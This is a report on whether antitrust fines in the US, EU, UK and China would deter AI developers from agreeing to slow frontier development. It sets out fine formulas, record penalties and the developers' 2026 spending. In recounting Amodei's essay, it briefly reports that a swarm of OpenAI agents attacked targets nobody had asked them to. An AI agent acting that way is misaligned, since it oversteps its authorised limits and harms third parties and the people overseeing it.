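# Whether antitrust fines would deter AI developers from agreeing to slow down

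## The proposed AI slowdown and why competition law applies to it

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits agreements between rival companies that restrict competition between them. The best-known cases concern prices. In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division) all spoke in favour of slowing AI development for the sake of safety. These companies are frontier AI developers, meaning that they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If they agreed with each other to slow or pause the development or release of more capable models (a "slowdown agreement"), they would also run a real risk of breaking the law in both the United States and the European Union.

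One possible penalty for breaking competition law is a fine paid to the state. The largest such fines on record are a few billion dollars. The largest AI developers invest tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so any fine might seem too small to stop them.

### What the developers proposed in 2026

The year's proposals began with *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it on 4 June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company reported that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. It argued that the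 world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development while safety research and institutions caught up.

Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions Anthropic attached. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

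In July, employees of the competing companies published a joint statement on the subject, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures, and more than 1,200 by the time *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) was published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate pace, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he hoped the laboratories would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before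 the government became involved.

An essay that Amodei published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), set off the legal dispute by proposing a slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next ones. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thought that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

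Amodei's plan had three steps, with quite different legal implications. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's so they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, governments try to bring in authoritarian states. Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was asking for less than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

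Amodei asked the government to mediate between the laboratories "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such a waiver would protect the companies while they talked, but it might well not protect an agreement on pace that came out of the talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's wish for an exemption a ruse.

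Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call to slow down, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Huamani listed Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, among those who publicly agreed the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

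Altman took a different position on the waiver. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, but said that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work on "providing this confidence". He made this remark two days after Amodei's essay (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Work on "confidence" could mean sharing safety tests, which is fairly safe legally, or agreeing on speed, which is not. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots took the second view, and on 18 September they filed a lawsuit, Buist v. Anthropic, alleging that an unlawful agreement already existed.

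By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. He described Anthropic's existing steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

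OpenAI proposed a limit on capability itself. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number means better predictions. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

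### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it to agreements about output, quality and new products as well as prices. A slowdown agreement affects all three. Currently, a developer that delays a better model loses customers to whichever rival releases one first, which is a large part of why new models arrive so quickly. If the main rivals agree to hold back, they remove that pressure, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee for a model that improves more slowly.

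The European rule fits a slowdown more closely. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. Its first example is price-fixing, and its second is agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. An agreement between AI developers to train less capable models, or to build fewer data centres for a time, fits the second example with almost no need for interpretation. The European Commission, which enforces the article, relied on that example in 2021 against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum but had not fixed prices.

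Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A slowdown agreement would fit this exemption awkwardly because its parties would have to show that developing a technology more slowly promotes progress, though they might argue that a safer technology is a better one.

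They would also have to make that judgement themselves. Constantin was nearly right to say that Amodei could ask Washington for a waiver but had nobody to ask in Europe. Until 2004 companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and obtain an individual exemption, but since then they have had to assess their own agreements and bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission can still give informal guidance on novel questions, but its guidance letters do not bind the courts. An American waiver would have no force in Europe.

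### Agreeing, slowing alone and watching each other

Both rules apply only when companies coordinate. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model breaks neither, whatever its reasons. Huamani reported that even the Buist plaintiffs do not object to companies individually slowing down for safety.

A developer that slows down alone achieves little. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the race without bringing about the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead recalled the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others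 would follow if it did.

Parallel conduct, in which rivals watch each other and match what they see, falls between a solitary decision and an agreement. For example, one developer might announce a three-month delay and a second might respond by delaying its own model, without either having promised anything. American law mostly tolerates this. In Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, where a few large firms recognise their shared interests and price accordingly, as "not in itself unlawful". In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), it held that a plaintiff who alleges only parallel conduct, with nothing to suggest a prior agreement, has not stated a claim. Courts seem to have little reason to treat matching delays more harshly than matching prices.

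That protection is weaker than it looks for companies that make their proposals in public. An agreement under the Sherman Act doesn't require a signature or a secret meeting. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as addressees and demanded restrictions on how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. It was enough that they knew they were being invited to join a common plan and took part. AI developers would be in a somewhat similar position if one chief executive published an invitation to slow down and rivals publicly accepted it and then slowed down. The resemblance would be much weaker if they accepted but didn't slow down.

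*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argued for a broader definition of unlawful agreement, one that does not require collective decision-making, private information or shared intent. Under this definition, tacit coordination can count as an agreement when it is made possible by an inefficient mechanism that a court could practicably remedy. The paper is about pricing software, but a plaintiff might try the same reasoning on a shared auditor or a common perplexity limit. The plaintiff would first have to show that the mechanism was inefficient, which the developers would dispute on safety grounds. European law is already partly in line with this approach, since its concept of a concerted practice covers rivals who knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, even without reaching an agreement.

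How much legal risk a slowdown carries therefore depends on its design. Felstead analyzed a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the model meets set safety thresholds.

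Felstead saw little legal concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone. The legal risk rises sharply if the companies sign an agreement to pause. If each company instead contracts separately with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. Most importantly, Felstead observed that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause work but would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem, because a vaguer pact would be legally safer but would slow them down less.

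A binding statute would remove most of the difficulty. If the law required every developer to stop at a given threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. This helps explain why Amodei's November essay consisted largely of proposals for legislation.

### The two American tests

Read literally, the Sherman Act would ban nearly every business contract, since every contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court therefore held in the 1911 Standard Oil case that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints. American courts now have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

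Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements, the court weighs effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendants may then show that the agreement benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that they could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

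Whether a court applied the per se rule or the rule of reason would matter a great deal to AI developers. A coordinated pause is, in form, a promise between competitors not to develop and release products, and Felstead thought a formal version risked per se treatment for that reason. He cited NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), where the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors outright because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. The case concerned limits on televised football set by the NCAA, the association that governs American college sport. Although these limited output, the Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its rivals agree on some things, and the NCAA still lost. AI developers would have to argue that safe frontier AI similarly needs some agreement among rivals, which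 is harder to show because each of them already sells its models without one.

Even under the rule of reason, a slowdown agreement could still be found unlawful, because the rule weighs benefits to competition and courts have been reluctant to count public safety as one. The law is unsettled enough that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, asked its contributors whether antitrust law should treat a slower, coordinated rollout as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

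### The argument that fines would not matter

For a company deciding whether to join a slowdown agreement, the prohibition matters to the extent that breaking it costs something. The argument that the cost is negligible has three steps:

1. The largest competition fines on record are small beside the annual budgets of the largest AI developers.
2. Companies ignore costs that are small beside their budgets.
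3. Competition fines would therefore not deter these developers from making a slowdown agreement.

Supporters of a slowdown could use this conclusion to argue that the developers should go ahead without waiting for a waiver, while people who distrust the developers could use it to argue that the fines are too low.

The first step can be checked against figures, although a record fine is only the largest that authorities have imposed so far, and the legal maximum for a given company may be much higher. The second step is more doubtful. A company considering breaking the law has reason to compare the fine with what it would gain, as well as with its budget. In an ordinary cartel, an agreement between competitors to restrict competition, the gain is higher profit, which can easily exceed the fine. In a slowdown agreement, each developer holds back the product it hopes to sell. If it gains little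 or nothing from doing so, even a fine it could easily afford may deter it.

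## How competition fines are set and the largest on record

Most competition authorities start from the sales that the offence affected, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They adjust that figure and then check it against a legal maximum. Because fines are based on sales rather than budgets, a company with larger sales than those fined so far could face a fine above the current records.

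### The European formula

The European Commission may fine a company that infringes Article 101 intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to. In 2007, for example, it found an infringement by Mastercard but imposed no fine (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*). The Commission sets fines under guidelines it issued in 2006. The previous guidelines had led to fines that were too low for large companies, particularly in long-lasting cartels, according to the Commission's public factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021).

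The Commission starts from the company's relevant sales, meaning its sales of the products that the infringement directly or indirectly concerned. It counts sales within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), normally in the last full year of the infringement. It takes up to 30% of that figure, depending on how serious the infringement was, and multiplies the result by the number of years the infringement lasted.

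Gentile and colleagues reviewed the Commission's decisions up to mid-2020 and found that it used 15% to 17%, near the middle of the range, in most cartel cases and never less than 15%. The highest was 25%, for makers of marine hoses who had fixed prices and shared out contracts in an almost worldwide market. In non-cartel cases, the Commission used 2% to 11%. Under the guidelines, agreements to limit output belong in the upper part of the range, along with price-fixing and market-sharing, and a slowdown agreement would probably fall there too.

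In cartel cases the Commission adds a one-off "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's relevant sales. A fine that grew only with time would be low for a short cartel, and the entry fee is meant to deter companies from joining one at all. The Commission has nearly always used the same percentage for the entry fee as for the annual amount.

The Commission then adjusts the fine for each company's conduct. It can add up to 100% for each earlier infringement of a similar kind, and has usually added 50% or 60%. It has also added 30% or 50% for companies that led a cartel. An AI developer whose chief executive invited rivals into an agreement might risk that increase, although the companies that received it had done more than that. Sasol, a South African chemicals company, for example, chaired the candle-wax cartel's meetings and sent out the invitations.

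The Commission can also reduce a fine if the company played only a limited part in the conduct, or if legislation or public authorities encouraged it. If European governments had publicly called for a slowdown, the developers could use that to argue for a reduction.

The guidelines allow two further increases for deterrence. The Commission may raise the fine of a company whose turnover (total sales revenue) is much larger than the relevant sales. It may also raise a fine so that it exceeds the company's illegal gains.

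EU law then caps the fine for each infringement at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the business year before the decision. On its current page about fines, the European Commission specifies that this turnover covers the whole group, meaning the highest parent company that it holds liable and all of that company's subsidiaries. For Google DeepMind, it would include the advertising revenue of its parent, Alphabet, if the Commission held Alphabet liable. A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) put the average length of competition investigations in 2025 at 948 days, or about two years and seven months. An AI developer's revenue can multiply in that time, which would raise the maximum fine.

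Companies that cooperate pay less. The first member of a cartel to report it with sufficient evidence can escape the fine entirely. MAN, which reported a cartel of European truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, according to the law firm Mallesons. The next company to come forward can have its fine reduced by up to 50%, and a company that settles with the Commission gets a further 10% reduction. In exceptional cases, the Commission also lowers a fine that would seriously endanger the company's survival.

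The guidelines allow the Commission to depart from this method when a case requires it. In 2024 it fined Apple for forbidding music-streaming apps to tell iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The usual calculation produced about €40 million. The Commission added a lump sum of €1.8 billion for deterrence, reasoning that much of the harm to users was not monetary and so a revenue-based formula could not capture it. A slowdown agreement would raise the same difficulty, since much of the loss to customers would be in the quality of models rather than in money, and the Commission could again add a lump sum.

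### A worked example

Suppose a company sells €10 billion of AI services a year in the European Economic Area, has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, and takes part in a slowdown agreement for two years. The Commission chooses 16% for both the annual amount and the entry fee, and makes no adjustments.

1. The annual amount is 16% of €10 billion, or €1.6 billion. For two years that makes €3.2 billion.
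2. The entry fee is another €1.6 billion, which brings the total to €4.8 billion.
3. The legal maximum is 10% of €40 billion, or €4 billion, so the company's fine is €4 billion.

If the agreement had lasted one year, the fine would have been €3.2 billion, below the maximum. If the company had been the second to come forward in the two-year case and had received the full 50% reduction, it would have paid €2 billion.

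If the Commission uses the same percentage *g* for both parts, the fine before adjustments is *g* × *S* × (*T* + 1), where *S* is the company's relevant sales and *T* is the duration in years. The fine reaches the maximum sooner when the agreement affects more of the company's business. At 16%, it takes a year and a half if the affected European sales make up a quarter of the company's turnover, and more than thirty years if they make up 2%.

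A real case would probably begin with a dispute about which sales are relevant. The developers could argue that they had agreed only about future models, which had no sales yet. The Commission would presumably count sales of the existing models, because customers kept buying them while they waited for new ones. It similarly counted sales of the cars that contained the exhaust-cleaning systems in the 2021 diesel-exhaust case.

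### Criminal fines in the United States

American federal law does not cap fines at a share of turnover. It also allows fines only in criminal cases, so a company that breaks the Sherman Act for the first time pays one only if it pleads guilty or a court convicts it.

The Sherman Act limits a company's fine to $100 million, a maximum Congress raised from $10 million in 2004. A separate statute on federal crimes in general allows an alternative maximum of twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater. Competition fines above $100 million rely on this alternative, and most come from plea agreements in which the company doesn't contest the prosecutors' figures.

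A company that does contest them has some protection, because the Supreme Court held in Southern Union v. United States (2012) that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises a criminal fine above its ordinary maximum. Prosecutors have met that standard at least once. A jury found that a cartel of display-panel makers had gained at least $500 million, and in 2012 a judge fined one member, AU Optronics of Taiwan, $500 million. The company argued on appeal that only its own gain should count, but the appeals court allowed the gains of all the members to be counted.

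Proving gain or loss would be harder with a slowdown agreement. Prosecutors could try to prove the loss to customers, but they would have to put a price on models that nobody had released. They could try to prove the developers' gain, perhaps from money saved on chips and data centres, but the developers would reply that they had also given up revenue. The statute also bars judges from using the alternative maximum if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. If prosecutors failed, the maximum fine would be $100 million per company per count.

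Within the legal maximum, judges consult a federal sentencing guideline. It sets a base fine of 20% of the affected commerce, meaning the company's sales of the affected goods or services over the whole conspiracy. The 20% stands in for customers' losses, so that courts do not have to measure the overcharge in each case. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a factor for the company's culpability, which depends on its size, the involvement of its senior managers, its record and its cooperation. For competition offences this factor ranges from 0.75 to 4, so the recommended fine is between 15% and 80% of the affected commerce.

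For a company with $10 billion of affected American sales and a middling culpability score, the factor would be between 1 and 2 and the recommended fine between $2 billion and $4 billion. The judge could impose a fine of that size only if prosecutors also proved a gain or loss of at least half the amount. If they proved a loss of $600 million, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. If they proved no gain or loss, it would be $100 million. The guideline has been advisory since 2005, so the judge could also impose a smaller fine than it recommends. It was written with price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation in mind, and the developers would certainly argue that it fits a safety agreement badly.

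The government can instead bring a civil case, which carries no fine. In such a case, the Department of Justice asks a judge to order the company to stop the conduct or undo its effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition authority, can issue such orders itself, and a company risks civil penalties only if it later disobeys. American monopolisation cases are nearly always civil. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising, and it paid no fine in either case.

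One recent civil case resembles a slowdown agreement fairly closely. The FTC investigated whether several truck and engine makers had broken competition law by joining a "Clean Truck Partnership" with California's air-quality regulator. It closed the investigation in August 2025, A&O Shearman reported, after the manufacturers promised not to enforce an agreement to cut their output of combustion-engine trucks and not to make similar agreements in future, and they paid no fine.

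Some states, including California, let their attorneys general seek civil penalties under state competition law. These penalties are small compared with the largest federal fines, but federal fines have become small too. According to A&O Shearman, American cartel fines totaled $1.6 million in 2025, the lowest figure in recent memory.

### Britain and China

Britain has the same limit as the European Union, 10% of worldwide group turnover. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law there, also starts from a percentage of relevant sales, up to 30%, but counts only sales in the United Kingdom. British fines of every kind came to $182.6 million in 2025, mostly from four banks whose traders had shared information about government bond auctions.

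China's Anti-Monopoly Law sets a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. Since a 2022 amendment, the national authority can multiply the fine by two to five in especially serious cases, so the maximum is in theory 50% of the previous year's sales, the highest of the four. China's law matters less for a slowdown agreement among American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

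### The largest fines

The table lists the largest fines for abuse of dominance (the misuse of market power by one company), along with leading cartel fines. Each share is the fine as first imposed divided by worldwide turnover in the year before the decision. Alibaba's share instead uses its 2019 sales in China, as the Chinese authority did.

| Case | Year | Offence | Amount imposed | After appeal | Share of turnover |
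|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Android (EU) | 2018 | Abuse of dominance | €4.34 billion | €4.125 billion, final in 2026 | 4.4% |
| Google AdTech (EU) | 2025 | Abuse of dominance | €2.95 billion | Appeal announced | 0.9% |
| Google Shopping (EU) | 2017 | Abuse of dominance | €2.42 billion | Upheld in full, 2024 | 3.0% |
| Alibaba (China) | 2021 | Abuse of dominance | 18.2 billion yuan (about €2.3 billion) | No appeal | 4.0% |
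| Apple music streaming (EU) | 2024 | Abuse of dominance | €1.8 billion | Appeal filed | 0.5% |
| Google AdSense (EU) | 2019 | Abuse of dominance | €1.49 billion | Annulled, 2024 | 1.3% |
| Trucks, all companies (EU) | 2016–17 | Cartel | €3.81 billion | Unchanged | Varies |
| Daimler's part of the trucks fine | 2016 | Cartel | €1.01 billion | No appeal | 0.7% |
| Scania's part of the trucks fine | 2017 | Cartel | €0.88 billion | Upheld in full, 2024 | About 8% |
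| Citicorp (US) | 2015 | Cartel | $925 million | Guilty plea | 1.2% |
| Car emissions, all companies (EU) | 2021 | Cartel | €875 million | No appeal | Under 0.5% for each |

The Android fine punished Google for using its phone software to protect its search engine, in particular by requiring phone makers to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, struck out one of the Commission's findings, about payments to phone makers and network operators that installed no rival search service. It recalculated the fine and reduced it by only 5%. The higher court dismissed Google's last appeal in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), dated 2 July 2026. The final amount was worth about $4.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026).

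The Commission's fine on Google was still the record eight years later, when the EU's top court upheld it, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). Three weeks after the ruling, the Commission imposed the most prominent new fine of 2026, a much smaller €890 million, also on Google (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) reports that this was the largest total against one company under the Digital Markets Act. The act places special duties on a few very large online platforms, such as not favouring their own services. A slowdown agreement would not breach those duties, so the fine is little help in estimating the penalty for one.

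Google's other fines have had mixed results in court. The Shopping fine, for placing Google's own price-comparison service above rivals' in search results, survived two appeals. The AdSense fine concerned contracts with websites that displayed Google's search advertisements. The General Court annulled it because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long those contracts lasted. The AdTech fine, for favouring Google's own services in the market for online display advertising, is the most recent. *Trump goes to bat for Google with the EU* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Alphabet had promised to appeal.

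The Commission fined Google a total of about €11.2 billion in these four cases, of which about €9.5 billion still stands. Across all companies, it imposed more than €42 billion in fines between May 2004 and August 2024, and the courts upheld about €37 billion of that, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Skadden's *Fining policy and principles* (2015) notes that the General Court can increase a fine on appeal as well as reduce it.

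Fines under privacy law can be just as large, but they don't belong in this comparison because developers would not break privacy law by agreeing to slow down. Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion in 2019, and the Irish data protection authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023. Both cases were about the handling of personal data. Privacy laws also set their own limits on fines, which in the EU is 4% of worldwide turnover.

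### Why the cartel records are the closer comparison

The six largest fines on single companies in the table were all for abuse of dominance. The authorities would treat a slowdown agreement as a cartel, and the record fines for cartels are much lower. Daimler's fine in the trucks case, the highest the Commission has imposed on one cartel member, is about a quarter of the Android fine.

The trucks case is the largest cartel case on record. The truck makers, which together made about nine out of ten medium and heavy trucks produced in Europe, colluded from 1997 to 2011. Fortune (2016) reported that the first decision, for €2.93 billion, was the Commission's biggest antitrust fine up to then. Scania refused to settle, and its fine a year later brought the total to €3.81 billion. No later cartel case has come close to that total. The largest cartel fine anywhere in 2025 was $1.1 billion, which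 the Italian authority divided among seven oil companies.

The largest fine any company has paid for breaking the US Sherman Act is lower still, at $925 million. Citicorp, part of the banking group Citigroup, paid it after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring with other banks to manipulate the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro.

The nearest precedents in subject matter are two European cases about cars. The European Commission's *Cartels cases statistics* lists an €875 million fine for one of them, an agreement on diesel exhaust that lasted more than five years. The Volkswagen group paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the agreement. The Commission gave the companies an additional reduction because it had never condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development. AI developers could not count on the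 same reduction, because the case is now a precedent.

In 2025 the Commission fined fifteen car manufacturers and their trade association a total of $517.7 million. They had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing old cars, and not to advertise how recyclable their cars were beyond what the law required.

The Commission treats cartels more harshly than abuses of dominance, even though the record fines for dominance are larger. It applies a higher percentage to cartels and always adds the entry fee. Google's Android fine would probably have been higher if the offence had been a cartel with the same sales over the same years. The dominance records are larger because Google and Apple are much larger than most members of cartels, and some of the abuses went on for many years. The invented AI company above, with €10 billion of relevant sales, would owe €3.2 billion after a single year, more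 than three times Daimler's fine for fourteen years in a cartel.

The Commission might not treat a public slowdown as an ordinary cartel. Its guidelines describe agreements to fix prices or limit output as usually secret, whereas the developers have discussed slowing down in essays and interviews. If the Commission accepted that an open agreement for safety was a different kind of infringement, it might choose a percentage nearer to those for non-cartel cases. The developers might also get a reduction for stopping as soon as the Commission intervened, which it refuses to members of secret cartels. They could not rely on either, because the formal definition of the offence does not depend on secrecy.

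How heavily a cartel fine weighs on a company depends largely on how much else the company sells. The European Commission's *Cartel Statistics* (2021) covers 361 fines that it imposed on cartel members under the 2006 guidelines up to the end of 2019. In 55% of them, the company paid less than 1% of its worldwide turnover. In 7%, it paid between 9% and 10%, at or just under the legal maximum. In the trucks case, Daimler's fine came to 0.7% of its turnover because it also sold a great many cars. Scania's fine was smaller but came to about 8% of its turnover, because it sold mostly trucks and buses and the Commission did not hold its owner, Volkswagen, liable. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, are closer to Scania's position, while Google, with its advertising business, is closer to Daimler's.

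## What AI developers spend and how the fines compare

The largest AI budgets go to capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion on such assets in 2026, according to company guidance collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The record competition fine, imposed on Google in the Android case, is about $4.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend heavily, but mostly on renting computing power, so their figures need separate treatment.

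### Capital expenditure in 2026

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Most of these plans have grown since January, when Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. At the end of October, Fitzgerald noted only early qualitative guidance for 2027.

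Alphabet's quarterly figures suggest how fast it might be spending at the start of 2027. It spent $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan. If Alphabet kept up that fourth-quarter pace throughout 2027, it would spend $250–290 billion that year, though it has not promised to do so.

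SpaceX is spending less, but its spending is growing faster. It spent $19.6 billion on new assets in the third quarter, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect $35–40 billion in the fourth (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026* (2026)). The midpoint of that range would bring the half-year total to about $57 billion, or $114 billion at an annual rate. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, $5 billion less than it spent on new assets.

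Other estimates of the same spending are somewhat higher. In July, the data company FactSet put the large cloud companies' 2026 total at about $800 billion, because it included finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). A 10% difference in the budgets would barely change the comparison with fines.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn, hold and owe

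Anthropic first published detailed accounts on 26 October, in the filing for its share sale, and added third-quarter results a week later. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

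Anthropic's loss was partly due to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also noted a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

Before the share sale, Anthropic already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion, out of $141 billion that the company had ever raised, which would mean it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

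On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in a sale worth $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). About $79.4 billion of this was for the company, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The remaining amount matches the value of the 23.6 million shares that existing holders planned to sell under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Seven business partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Altogether, Anthropic could expect to have well over $200 billion.

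Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports that this total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments.

The figures available for OpenAI are older and rougher. It announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a share sale, with the timing undecided, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Because the filing is confidential, it does not make OpenAI's accounts public. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In March it announced that it had raised $122 billion, some of it payable in later instalments, and that it was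 taking in $2 billion a month.

### Why these figures measure different things

Alphabet buys data centres, while Anthropic has mostly rented space in other companies', so most of Anthropic's computing costs appear in its accounts as running expenses rather than capital expenditure. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, less than Alphabet spent on an average day in the third quarter.

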